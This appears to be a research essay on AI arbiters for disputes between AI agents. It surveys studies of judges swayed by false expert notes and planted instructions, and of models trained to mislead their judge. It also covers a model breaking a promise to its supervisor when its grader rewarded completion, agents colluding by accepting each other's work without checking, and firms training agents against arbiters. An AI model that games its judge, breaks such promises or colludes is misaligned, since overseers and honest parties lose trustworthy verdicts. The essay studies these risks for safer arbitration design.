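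The judges seemed much better at dealing with bad reasoning they could see. When the better answer was altered to contain a fallacy, they moved away from it in 89–97% of cases. They may not have spotted the fallacy, since Opus moved away almost as often when an answer merely sounded angry. But a judge can at least find a fallacy by reading the answer, which isn't enough to tell whether a book cited in a well-formatted reference exists.

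### A false expert and a judge that can check

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether giving a judge tools to investigate for itself protects it from false authority. Four models received the full record of an AI agent's work and tools for actions such as running code, querying a database or searching the web, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. The five sets of tasks covered databases, file organisation, web research, terminal commands and software repairs. An independent check supplied the correct verdict for each case.

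Each model judged every case three times, and its majority verdict counted. It then repeated the process with an extra sentence in its instructions, which falsely claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. In one case, the judge confirmed both with and without this sentence that all 200 customer records had reached the new database, but with the sentence it marked the work as failed out of deference to the expert.

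The table below pools the published counts for each judge. The last two columns compare accuracy without the note and with a note that always favors the wrong answer.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Range over the five sets of tasks | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with a misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
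| Qwen3 235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Overall, the note overturned about a quarter of the correct verdicts, but the rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs (10 of 393 verdicts) to 77% for Qwen on databases (36 of 47). A few verdicts might have changed on a rerun anyway, so the 3% may be mostly noise. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so a service that chose its arbiter by accuracy on honest cases could pick the one that is easiest to mislead. Sonnet's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Sonnet had also done the work in two of the five sets. Brown and colleagues suggest that a preference for its own work could have made its favourable verdicts harder to overturn.

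When the Claude judges changed a verdict, they had usually investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. Three models compared each judge's reasoning with and without the note and put 67% of Sonnet's changed verdicts and 75% of Opus's in this category. The other two judges more often cut the search short or made up a reason to agree. The Claude judges were also slightly more likely to change a correct verdict when they took more steps. Harder cases probably need more steps, so this doesn't show that investigating made them worse, but it is a reason not to count on longer investigations to fix the problem.

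Deferring to an expert can be right, since real experts know things that an arbiter doesn't. When a judge's first verdict was wrong, the note pointed towards the truth and often led the judge to correct the verdict. With the note, Sonnet made 81 corrections and 78 new errors, while Opus made 150 corrections and 287 new errors. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut the share of Sonnet's correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, and the share of its wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. The 18% is higher than the figure in the table, presumably because this test weighted the cases differently. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what the misleading note would be like, so it might work less well against other false claims.

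The note was in the judge's own instructions, where a party normally can't write. In a separate test, Sonnet had to list the kinds of mistake an agent had made. A false expert claim in the instructions led it to add 77% of the mistakes it had not already listed, compared with 43% when the same claim was in the record of the agent's work. A party's own claim of expert support would therefore probably have a weaker effect than the table suggests. The full effect might still occur if the service itself puts an earlier opinion into the arbiter's instructions, such as the result of a first screening by a cheaper model.

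Claims that the work contained specific mistakes had two to three times the effect of requests to check for them. Hedged claims had less effect, but even a note whose author admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about 8% of correct verdicts.

In the address list dispute, an arbiter with tools could send the test messages and find that about 1,820 addresses accept mail. It might still drop that finding if the seller's agent claimed that a data specialist had certified the whole list. The buyer's agent may have more to gain from a similar claim, because on four of the five sets of tasks, false reports that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false reports that it had succeeded. For databases, the rates were 61% for false reports of failure and 34% for false reports of success. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36%.

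### Sympathetic parties

Human judges respond to some things that have little to do with the law, and a model may respond to them less. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had previously given to 31 American federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

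Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o but sympathy didn't. The federal judges responded strongly to sympathy but not to precedent, while law students in the same experiment resembled the model. Even when told to consider sympathy, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The University of Chicago Law School reports that in a later experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case, AI models applied the rules without a mistake, whereas human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

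This is consistent with the finding about emotional wording. A defendant's sympathetic circumstances are facts in the case, and the model had a legal reason to set them aside. The angry answers in the CALM test differed only in tone. If the seller's agent pleaded that its owner runs a small business and badly needs the 400 dollars, the arbiter would probably not be swayed. The evidence for this is limited, because the main experiment used a single case and a model that is now old.

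Posner regards this strictness as a possible weakness, because experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result. That concern seems less important for a small commercial deal, where both sides gain from predicting how the arbiter will read the contract. A more practical problem is that a party could invent a precedent. A model that ignores sympathy but accepts citations could be easier to mislead this way than a human judge who is less bound by precedent. None of these experiments tested whether a model that ignores sympathy also accepts invented precedents.

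### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives the arbitration rules and the parties' submissions as one stream of text. It relies on its training to tell which parts to obey, and it does so imperfectly. At Arbitova, for example, the model reads the seller's delivered work directly, so the seller controls part of the model's input. Researchers often changed the verdicts of earlier language-model judges with planted instructions.

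Many current judges are much harder to manipulate. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian took 300 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and LLMBar, inserted text aimed at the judge into the wrong answer, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading inside the answers. The table shows the results for one of three kinds of inserted text, along with each judge's normal accuracy on LLMBar. Jev, DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide are decision models, which write no text.

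| Judge | Normal accuracy on LLMBar | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 89.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 87.4% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 88.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 67.3% | 77.3% |

Nine of the 14 decision models remained vulnerable, losing between 16.7% and 49.0% of their correct verdicts. Qwen3.5 4B, a small model that writes its verdicts, also remained vulnerable. Mercury-Decide was both the most accurate decision model on LLMBar and the most vulnerable, so ordinary accuracy is again a poor guide to resistance. Decision models are cheap, which could make them attractive to a service that handles small disputes.

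How a service puts the question to the model can matter as much as the choice of model. A second kind of added text overturned 5.1% of DReX-Max's correct verdicts when the model chose directly between two answers, and 21.7% when it worked through a checklist for each answer separately. But a checklist reduced the effect of the first kind of text for most of the vulnerable models, so a service can't assume that one format is safer for every model or every attack.

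Some judges became more accurate when the wrong answer contained an attempt to influence them. Haiku was right on 74.6% of the pairs without the added text and 88.1% with it. The text overturned 2.3% of Haiku's correct verdicts, or 1.7% of all pairs, so Haiku must have corrected mistakes on about 15% of the pairs, roughly 60% of its original mistakes. Subramanian concludes that the judges treated the text as evidence against the answer that contained it.

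This may be reasonable by Bayes' rule, because a party with a weak case has more to gain from cheating. But in the experiment the added text was always in the wrong answer, so distrusting it always helped. Testing with the text in the correct answer would show whether the judge rules against a party with a good claim because that party tried to influence it. A seller might also deliver such text unknowingly, for instance if its agent compiled the address list from other people's websites, and an arbiter that punished the attempt would then take 400 dollars from an innocent seller.

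Every judge was instructed to ignore claims about grading, so the experiment can't show how much of the resistance comes from that instruction. It isn't enough by itself, since Qwen3.5 4B had the same instruction and gave way in most cases. The added texts were also fixed in advance. A party that can practise on the arbiter's model, or train its own agent against it, might find more effective text.

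### When argument helps the arbiter

A party that argues well can also improve the verdict by pointing the arbiter to evidence it would otherwise have missed. In the story debates by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters led the judges to more truthful answers. This probably depended on both sides being able to argue, because each debater had a reason to expose the other's misrepresentations of the story.

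When a judge hears only one side, the result depends much more on whether that side is right than when it hears both. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a single adviser with two opposing debaters, using claims about Covid and the climate and with GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges. A single adviser arguing for the correct answer improved the judges' accuracy, but a confident adviser arguing for the wrong one sharply reduced it. Both judges were more stable when they heard two debaters, although GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

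Arbitova's procedure, which lists no reply from the seller, looks more like the single-adviser setup. Suppose the buyer's agent states confidently that "valid" always means deliverable in this trade. If nobody can dispute that, the arbiter has to spot the weakness by itself.

Telling the arbiter to be suspicious is not an adequate substitute for hearing the other side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge on programming problems. With a single advocate, the judge did better without instructions to treat the advocate's defence as biased and to check the solution independently. Those instructions had led it to reject correct solutions. In two-sided debates, removing the instructions made almost no difference.

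Debate can also introduce errors. In some of the programming cases, the judge reached the right verdict after the opening statements but the wrong one after the full debate, even though both debaters were correct. It tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and to trust them over what both debaters had told it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a broader limit in its title. A weaker model acting as arbiter may therefore gain little from a long exchange of submissions.

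*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers possible explanations for why debate among several judges sometimes makes their verdicts less reliable. It suggests that a forceful judge can win support for a plausible but false argument, and that an early argument can anchor the rest of the debate. In a dispute between two parties, such anchoring would favour the claimant, who files first.

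Rhetoric has much less influence when the arbiter can check a claim. If the seller's agent says that 1,920 addresses have the correct form and a working mail server, the arbiter can repeat the test with ordinary code, and the result doesn't depend on how well the agent argued. But if the agent says that most traders understand "valid" in that sense, the arbiter can't run a test, and the buyer's reply may be the only protection against a false claim.

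### A weak agent against a strong one

The buyer's reply protects the arbiter only if the buyer's agent can write a good one. Debate experiments often avoid this problem by measuring a judge's accuracy with evenly matched debaters. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of correct verdicts when two identical copies of a model debate each other. It measures persuasiveness separately, as the share of debates a model wins against a different model when each argues both sides equally often. A judge could therefore score well on accuracy and still tend to side with the stronger advocate.

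To illustrate how much a stronger agent could matter, suppose an arbiter is right in 80% of cases when the parties argue equally well, so the odds that the right side wins are 4 to 1. Suppose also that having the stronger agent triples a party's odds. Both numbers are invented.

| Who has the stronger agent? | Odds that the right side wins | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party | 4 to 1 | 80% |
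| The party that is right | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The party that is wrong | 4 to 3 | 57% |

If the stronger agent is on the right side half the time, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to about 75%. But a party with a good claim and a weaker agent wins 57% of the time instead of 80%, which costs it an average of about 91 dollars in a 400-dollar dispute. The stronger agent wins about 68% of its cases, although it is right in only half of them.

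In the address list dispute, suppose the buyer runs a small, cheap model and the seller runs one of the best available. The buyer's agent reports that 180 addresses failed and asks for its money back. The seller's agent argues that the contract doesn't mention test messages, that some mailboxes may only have been full, and that the buyer could have asked for a stricter guarantee. These arguments are all legitimate. The buyer's agent could reply that a customer list is useless if the customers can't be reached, but if it doesn't think of this obvious point, the arbiter may never see it.

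The buyer could pay for a stronger model to write its submission, but that wouldn't fully make up for having used a weaker agent before the dispute. If the buyer's agent didn't save the bounce messages or retry the full mailboxes, a better writer can't supply the missing evidence. The other party's stronger agent may also have negotiated better terms, and an arbiter that applies the contract faithfully will enforce them.

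An agent's own beliefs may also affect the outcome. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This helps the arbiter when those beliefs are true. But if most models assume that a valid address is one that accepts mail, the seller's agent will be less persuasive even if the contract and trade customs support the seller.

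An open question, such as what "valid" means, may have no agreed right answer against which to measure the arbiter. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) deals with this by having two advocates argue hard legal questions before a model and comparing the model's decisions as each advocate's quality changes. This can show how much a verdict depends on who argued the case, even when nobody can say which verdict was correct. If the buyer wins with a strong agent and loses with a weak one on the same contract and logs, the agent's quality has decided who gets the 400 dollars.

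## Can a party capture the arbiter without any agreement?

Capture is a lasting bias in the arbiter towards one party or class of parties, which somebody creates by influencing the selection, training or rules of the arbiter. An invented citation or a planted instruction affects only one case. Capture also differs from collusion, because the party and the arbiter don't coordinate. A captured arbiter may follow its instructions exactly in every case.

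If the seller in the address list dispute sells 5,000 lists a year under a standard contract, an arbiter that always accepts its reading of "valid" would be worth far more to it than the 400 dollars it would gain by winning this one case. The seller might get such an arbiter by choosing the model, learning how the model decides, training an agent against it, or having ties to the model's developer.

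### Choosing the model

A firm that drafts a contract can name the arbiter in the same clause that sends disputes to arbitration. Ast, George and Dean found that one model sided with Lemon's customers in 3 of 99 claims and another in 14, and their Wolters Kluwer article argues that this revives an old problem. Parties to commercial arbitration spend much of their effort on selecting the tribunal, because different arbitrators reach different results on the same facts. A company that knows which model version tends to find for it has every incentive to specify that version, and a consumer group that knows this too would want to object. But the company chooses the model once, when it designs the system, and a customer who loses two years later sees nothing odd in the award.

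The Lemon data support the premise that models differ in whom they favour, and any firm with a few hundred old claims could measure the difference cheaply. Ast, George and Dean give no example of a firm that has picked a model because of whom it favours, so the evidence for this route to capture is only indirect.

The best evidence that selection matters comes from human arbitration. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied roughly 5,000 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator sends both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side can strike a limited number of names. An industry-friendly arbitrator on the list was 50% more likely to be selected than a consumer-friendly one. Had both sides known the arbitrators equally well, each would have struck those who favoured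 its opponent, leaving someone near the middle. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or 33,600 dollars less in the median case.

Human arbitrators also earn nothing unless the parties select them. Egan and colleagues modelled a market in which arbitrators start with unbiased views of a fair award but compete for work. Since only the firms know who leans which way, every arbitrator gains by leaning a little towards the firms. The model implies that selecting arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average consumer award by 60,000 dollars. About 60% of that increase comes from removing the firms' advantage in using their strikes, and 40% from removing the whole pool's lean towards firms, which even a well-informed consumer can't avoid.

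A language model earns no fee, but its developer and the arbitration service do. If sellers decide which service their contracts name, a service that favours sellers will attract more business, and it can favour them by choosing one available version of a model over another. This inference is conjecture. But the buyer would be in a weaker position than the consumers Egan studied, because a standard contract that names one model gives the buyer no candidates to strike.

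Ast, George and Dean propose approved lists of models, disclosure of the model and version used in each case, and a procedure for challenging a model whose known leaning looks unfair. Evidence from human arbitration suggests that these measures would help less than hoped. An approved list would exclude the worst models but still let the firm choose the approved model most favorable to it. Disclosure helps only a party that knows how that version tends to decide, and knowing the arbitrators' names was not enough to protect consumers in the securities cases. In Egan and colleagues' model, letting both sides strike more arbitrators lowered consumer awards, because firms used their strikes better.

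Even equal knowledge may not fix this. *Does Information About Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (2023) argues that party vetoes can distort arbitrators' decisions even when both sides have one. For example, a developer that wanted its model to avoid vetoes might tune it until buyers and sellers won equally often, even if sellers deserved to win 70% of the cases. Taking the choice of arbiter away from both parties avoids this and matches the change that helped consumers most directly in Egan's estimates. But it leaves open who would maintain the list when every new model version may decide differently, a question Ast, George and Dean raise themselves.

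### Learning what wins

Firms do better before human arbitrators if they arbitrate often. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 1,213 awards in employment disputes that the American Arbitration Association administered between 2003 and 2007. Employees won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared once in the data and 16.9% against employers that appeared more than once. Much of this gap may have nothing to do with the arbitrator, because large employers can afford better lawyers, may treat their staff more fairly, and may settle the strongest claims before a hearing.

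Colvin therefore also compared repeat employers with one another. Employees won 18.6% of cases when the arbitrator heard only one dispute involving that employer, and 12.0% when the same arbitrator heard several. Arbitrators may have favoured employers in the hope of more work, or employers may have learned which arbitrators to go back to. The evidence is fairly weak. Only 216 awards came from repeated pairings, and the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level if the first case of each pairing doesn't count.

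In a preliminary paper, *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) analysed 4,570 consumer awards from the same association. They concluded that repeat players' advantage probably comes from the kind of companies they are rather than from experience in arbitration. This might also explain part of Colvin's narrower gap. An employer with 50 cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than an employer with two, so the repeated pairings probably involve the largest companies.

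Experience may count for little before human arbitrators because a firm can't learn much from a few dozen awards. If one wording of the seller's standard answer wins 50% of cases and another wins 55%, the number of cases needed to detect the difference reliably is roughly

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² = 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600

for each wording, where *p* is the win rate and *d* the difference. No human arbitrator hears 3,200 disputes from one firm.

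Both sides can query the arbiter's model without limit, but only a side with many disputes would recover the cost. With private access to the model, the seller could run 3,200 mock disputes in a day, which would cost 96 dollars at an assumed three cents each. Five extra percentage points are worth 20 dollars in a 400-dollar dispute, so the seller would recover the cost by its fifth case. The buyer has only one case and would spend 96 dollars to gain 20.

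The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator already gives parties a modest version of such access. LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) lists refining a legal or negotiation strategy among the simulator's uses. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, the user supplies both sides' arguments. A party can therefore also find out which reply from its opponent would most damage its case.

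Learning how the arbiter decides doesn't change the arbiter, and by itself is well-informed advocacy. It becomes capture when the party uses what it has learned to set the rules. For example, a seller might learn from its tests that the arbiter puts the burden of proof on the claimant unless the contract says otherwise. The seller could then leave the burden of proof out of its standard contract, and every later buyer would start at a disadvantage. The repeat-player studies give this route some indirect support, but the effect of cheap private queries is a conjecture based on their low price.

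### Training an agent against the arbiter

A party with enough cases could also train its agent by reinforcement learning, using the arbiter's verdict as the score. This strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed what such training can produce, although the study's aim was to find good judges for training, not to attack arbiters.

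The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its scores were used to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the reference judge's reasoning to reason before scoring. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, were then trained to answer users' requests, with one of the Qwen3 judges scoring every answer from 0 to 9. After training, the reference judge evaluated their answers to 1,000 new requests.

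When the training judge did not reason, the models learned its weaknesses and eventually earned nearly perfect scores from it, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then steeply.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the Llama model had stopped doing the tasks. Instead, its answers misled the judge about what the request permitted and how good the response was. The model used this strategy consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, including with warnings about this exact strategy, but the reference judge still gave high scores.

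The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared two answers, which is closer to an arbiter's task, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

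The transfer had limits. The two Qwen models that trained with the scoring judges did much worse with GPT-4.1. When the small reasoning judges had learned without the reference judge's reasoning, the models trained on them fooled only those small judges. A party that can't train on the arbiter therefore needs a close imitation of it, which is easier to build if the arbiter is an open model whose reasoning anyone can record. Detailed published awards are otherwise desirable, but they might reveal some of the same information.

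The cost would deter a party with one dispute but not a large firm. A full training run used 64 processors for about 120 hours, which would cost about $11,520 at an assumed price of $1.50 per processor-hour. If the training raised the seller's chance of winning by ten percentage points, worth $40 a case, it would pay for itself after 288 disputes.

This route has been demonstrated on language-model judges but not on arbiters. The two stronger judges in the experiment are old models by late 2026, and fixed planted text has been much less effective on newer ones. The experiment also had no opponent to point out that the answer had ignored the request. The route is worrying because it requires no bad intent. A firm that rewarded its agent for winning disputes might end up with an agent that misleads arbiters, and might never read enough submissions to notice.

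Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

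Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing what the grader was said to reward therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks.

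An agent trained on verdicts might likewise report whatever it expects the arbiter to accept, even if its owner would prefer an honest account. If a service trained its arbiter on customers' ratings, and most ratings came from sellers who use the service every week, the arbiter could similarly learn to favor sellers. That would be capture through training, without any seller asking for it. Nobody has shown this happening. A simpler risk is that an arbiter trained on past awards, as the American Arbitration Association's was, will reproduce any bias in those awards.

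### When the developer has a stake

The company that develops the arbiter may also supply one party's model, have that party as a large customer, or write the instructions that the arbiter follows. Family preference is one consequence of a shared developer, but a judge can also favour another company's model if the two models learned from related data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect.

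Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. These "students" competed against each other, with the three original models, their "teachers", as judges. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers in the comparison. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other does.

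| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the effect isn't universal. The effect grew with the share of related training data and had no clear threshold below which it vanished. All the models are from 2024 or earlier.

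The effect makes it harder to find a neutral arbiter. A service might assign a GPT model to a dispute between a Claude agent and a Mistral agent because it comes from a third family, without knowing that the Mistral agent had learned from GPT's answers. Few developers disclose their training data. Asking the arbiter wouldn't help, because the judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' text. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier that could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so an outside test might work.

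A developer can also have an interest in the outcome. It has little reason to care who gets 400 dollars for an address list, but a ruling that one of its own agents malfunctioned could damage its business. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers more favourably than the other companies, but they found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favour to the maker and complete hostility to every other company.

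Finke and Casper found no such bias when models acted as scorers, which is closer to an arbiter's role. A bias towards the developer in disputes is therefore still conjectural. If it exists, the arbiter's written reasons may not reveal it. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests for this by asking models for forecasts that involve their own makers and checking whether the text mentions the conflict of interest. An arbitration service could apply the same check to draft awards.

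Whoever writes the arbiter's instructions can bias it without training the model. Finke and Casper cite xAI's Igor Babuschkin, who said that a change to the instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, had made it refuse to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In arbitration, one sentence about the burden of proof could be enough to favor one party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, says that an arbiter run by one of the parties is not as neutral as its role requires. It would allow such an arbiter only with a justification and the other party's agreement.

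### What independence would mean for a model

Human arbitrators have to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and parties can challenge and replace them for lack of independence. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Neutral in the Machine?* points out that nobody can challenge the AI system behind the Resolution Simulator in the same way. For the AI Arbitrator, the system proposes a checklist of conflicts for the parties to review, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*. A checklist of people and companies might not include links between the arbiter's model and the parties' models.

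Rules for auditors offer a more detailed guide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose financial ties, keep public registers of conflicts of interest, limit the other services they provide to companies they audit, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and company. Each of these rules might be adapted for arbiters.

| Rule for auditors | Possible counterpart for a model arbiter |
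|---|---|
| Disclose financial ties | The developer and the service disclose what each party pays them |
| Keep a register of conflicts | A public record shows which models learned from the arbiter's output, and whose cases or ratings trained the arbiter |
| Restrict other services | Whoever writes the arbiter's instructions does not help a party draft its contracts |
| Observe cooling-off periods | A version trained on a party's data does not decide that party's cases |

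Complete independence is probably impossible, because a few developers supply most of the capable models and large firms buy from several of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses a similar problem with a test of whether revenue from a client is large enough that a reasonable observer would see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. That test would let a developer's model decide a dispute involving one of the developer's ordinary subscribers, but not one involving a customer that provides a tenth of the developer's income.

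### Are fixed weights harder to capture than people?

Many people believe that AI systems lack the relationships and interests that can compromise people in power. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Albania's government, which said in 2025 that it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement to help fight corruption. They add that developers can, in principle, make AI decision makers transparent and auditable. On this view, a model with fixed weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) should be harder to capture than a person.

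Fixed weights prevent some kinds of capture. A frozen model has no stake in being appointed again, and it can't become friendlier to a firm after years of hearing its cases. Anyone with a copy can also rerun the same dispute many times with the parties' names or roles swapped, which is impossible with a human arbitrator. If the pairings Colvin studied had involved a frozen model, researchers could have used this test to separate bias from differences between the cases.

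But fixed weights also make the arbiter easier to exploit. A seller can practise on the same copy of the model that a researcher uses to test it, and a strategy that works once will keep working until somebody replaces the model. Nobody can read a bias towards sellers directly from billions of numbers, so an inspector has to find it by testing cases. The bias could also affect more disputes than a human arbitrator's would, since one person hears a limited number, while a single model might decide every dispute on a service.

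With a closed model, outsiders lose most of the benefits. They can't keep a copy, confirm that the weights are unchanged or see all the instructions, and the developer may retire the version they tested. Frequent updates give some protection against learning and training, because they make a party's accumulated knowledge out of date. But they also make earlier audits out of date, and a firm with thousands of cases can usually retest a new version before its customers can.

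## Could the arbiter and a party collude?

An arbiter and a party collude when they coordinate in a way that breaks the rules the arbiter is meant to apply. Collusion is explicit if they agree to it, for instance if the seller's agent offers the arbiter a share of the 400 dollars for a "release" verdict and the arbiter accepts. It is tacit if each adjusts to what it expects from the other without any agreement, as when a seller stops supplying evidence because the arbiter has stopped asking for it. Capture and family preference do not involve such coordination.

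No study has tested whether a language model arbiter will collude with a party to a dispute. The closest evidence comes from an economic model of human supervisors and from experiments in which language models check or grade one another's work.

### What an honest report has to pay

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal hires an agent and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the agent had an easy job and deserves less pay, and can hide this proof but not forge it. The agent therefore gains by paying the supervisor to keep quiet. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent could offer to suppress it.

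In the address list dispute, the service is the principal, the arbiter is the supervisor and the seller is the agent. Suppose the arbiter finds proof in the logs that the list fails even the seller's own test. An honest report sends 400 dollars back to the buyer. If the arbiter hides the proof, the seller keeps the money, so the seller would pay up to 400 dollars for that. Let *S* be the party's gain from a false verdict, *k* the value to the arbiter of each dollar of side payment (a secret payment may be worth less than an open one), and *w* the reward for an honest report. Collusion doesn't pay if

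*w* ≥ *kS*

With *k* = 1, the service would have to pay 400 dollars for an honest report, which is the price of the whole list and ten times the fee in Stone's draft. If a side payment loses half its value in transfer, 200 dollars is enough. The service can offer a smaller reward if it rechecks a share *q* of verdicts and charges a penalty *F* for hiding proof. The condition then becomes *w* + *qF* ≥ *kS*. With no reward, *k* = 1 and 5% of verdicts rechecked, the penalty would have to be 8,000 dollars.

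In Tirole's model, the supervisor can't forge proof, so a reward never tempts it to invent any. An arbiter interpreting the word "valid" has more freedom. If it earned money for each refund it could justify, it would have a reason to adopt the buyer's reading.

It is also unclear who would receive the payment. A bribe would probably go to the people who operate the arbiter, and that is ordinary corruption, which rewards and penalties can deter. The model itself may not respond to money. Suppose it gives money a weight α and has some other inclination *v* towards the false verdict, perhaps from habit or because it shares the party's model. It then reports honestly if

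α*w* ≥ α*kS* + *v*

If α is zero, payments have no effect, and the model reports honestly only if *v* isn't positive. If *v* is positive, the seller doesn't need to offer a bribe, and the service can't make the model honest by paying it more. Experiments would be needed to estimate how large *v* is.

### How leniency becomes normal

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had two agents work together for ten episodes and remember everything that happened. In each episode, each agent did a task, such as searching data or looking for a bug in code, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete work log. The logs typically ran from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but an agent could send only about 1,000, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rule.

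An arbitration service could create the same problem by accident. It might require a buyer to submit the full record of 2,000 test messages while limiting submissions to two pages.

In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), each agent earned 10 points if its verdict on the other's work was correct, and 10 more if the other's verdict on its own work was correct. The paper calculates that if the other agent's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it without evidence earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The model studied, Qwen3.6-27B, did about 87% of its tasks correctly, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected work presented without evidence was therefore told after most episodes that its verdict was wrong.

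Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. Luo and colleagues calculated the per-episode rate from the published data, using ten runs for each model.

| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | Own tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
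| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
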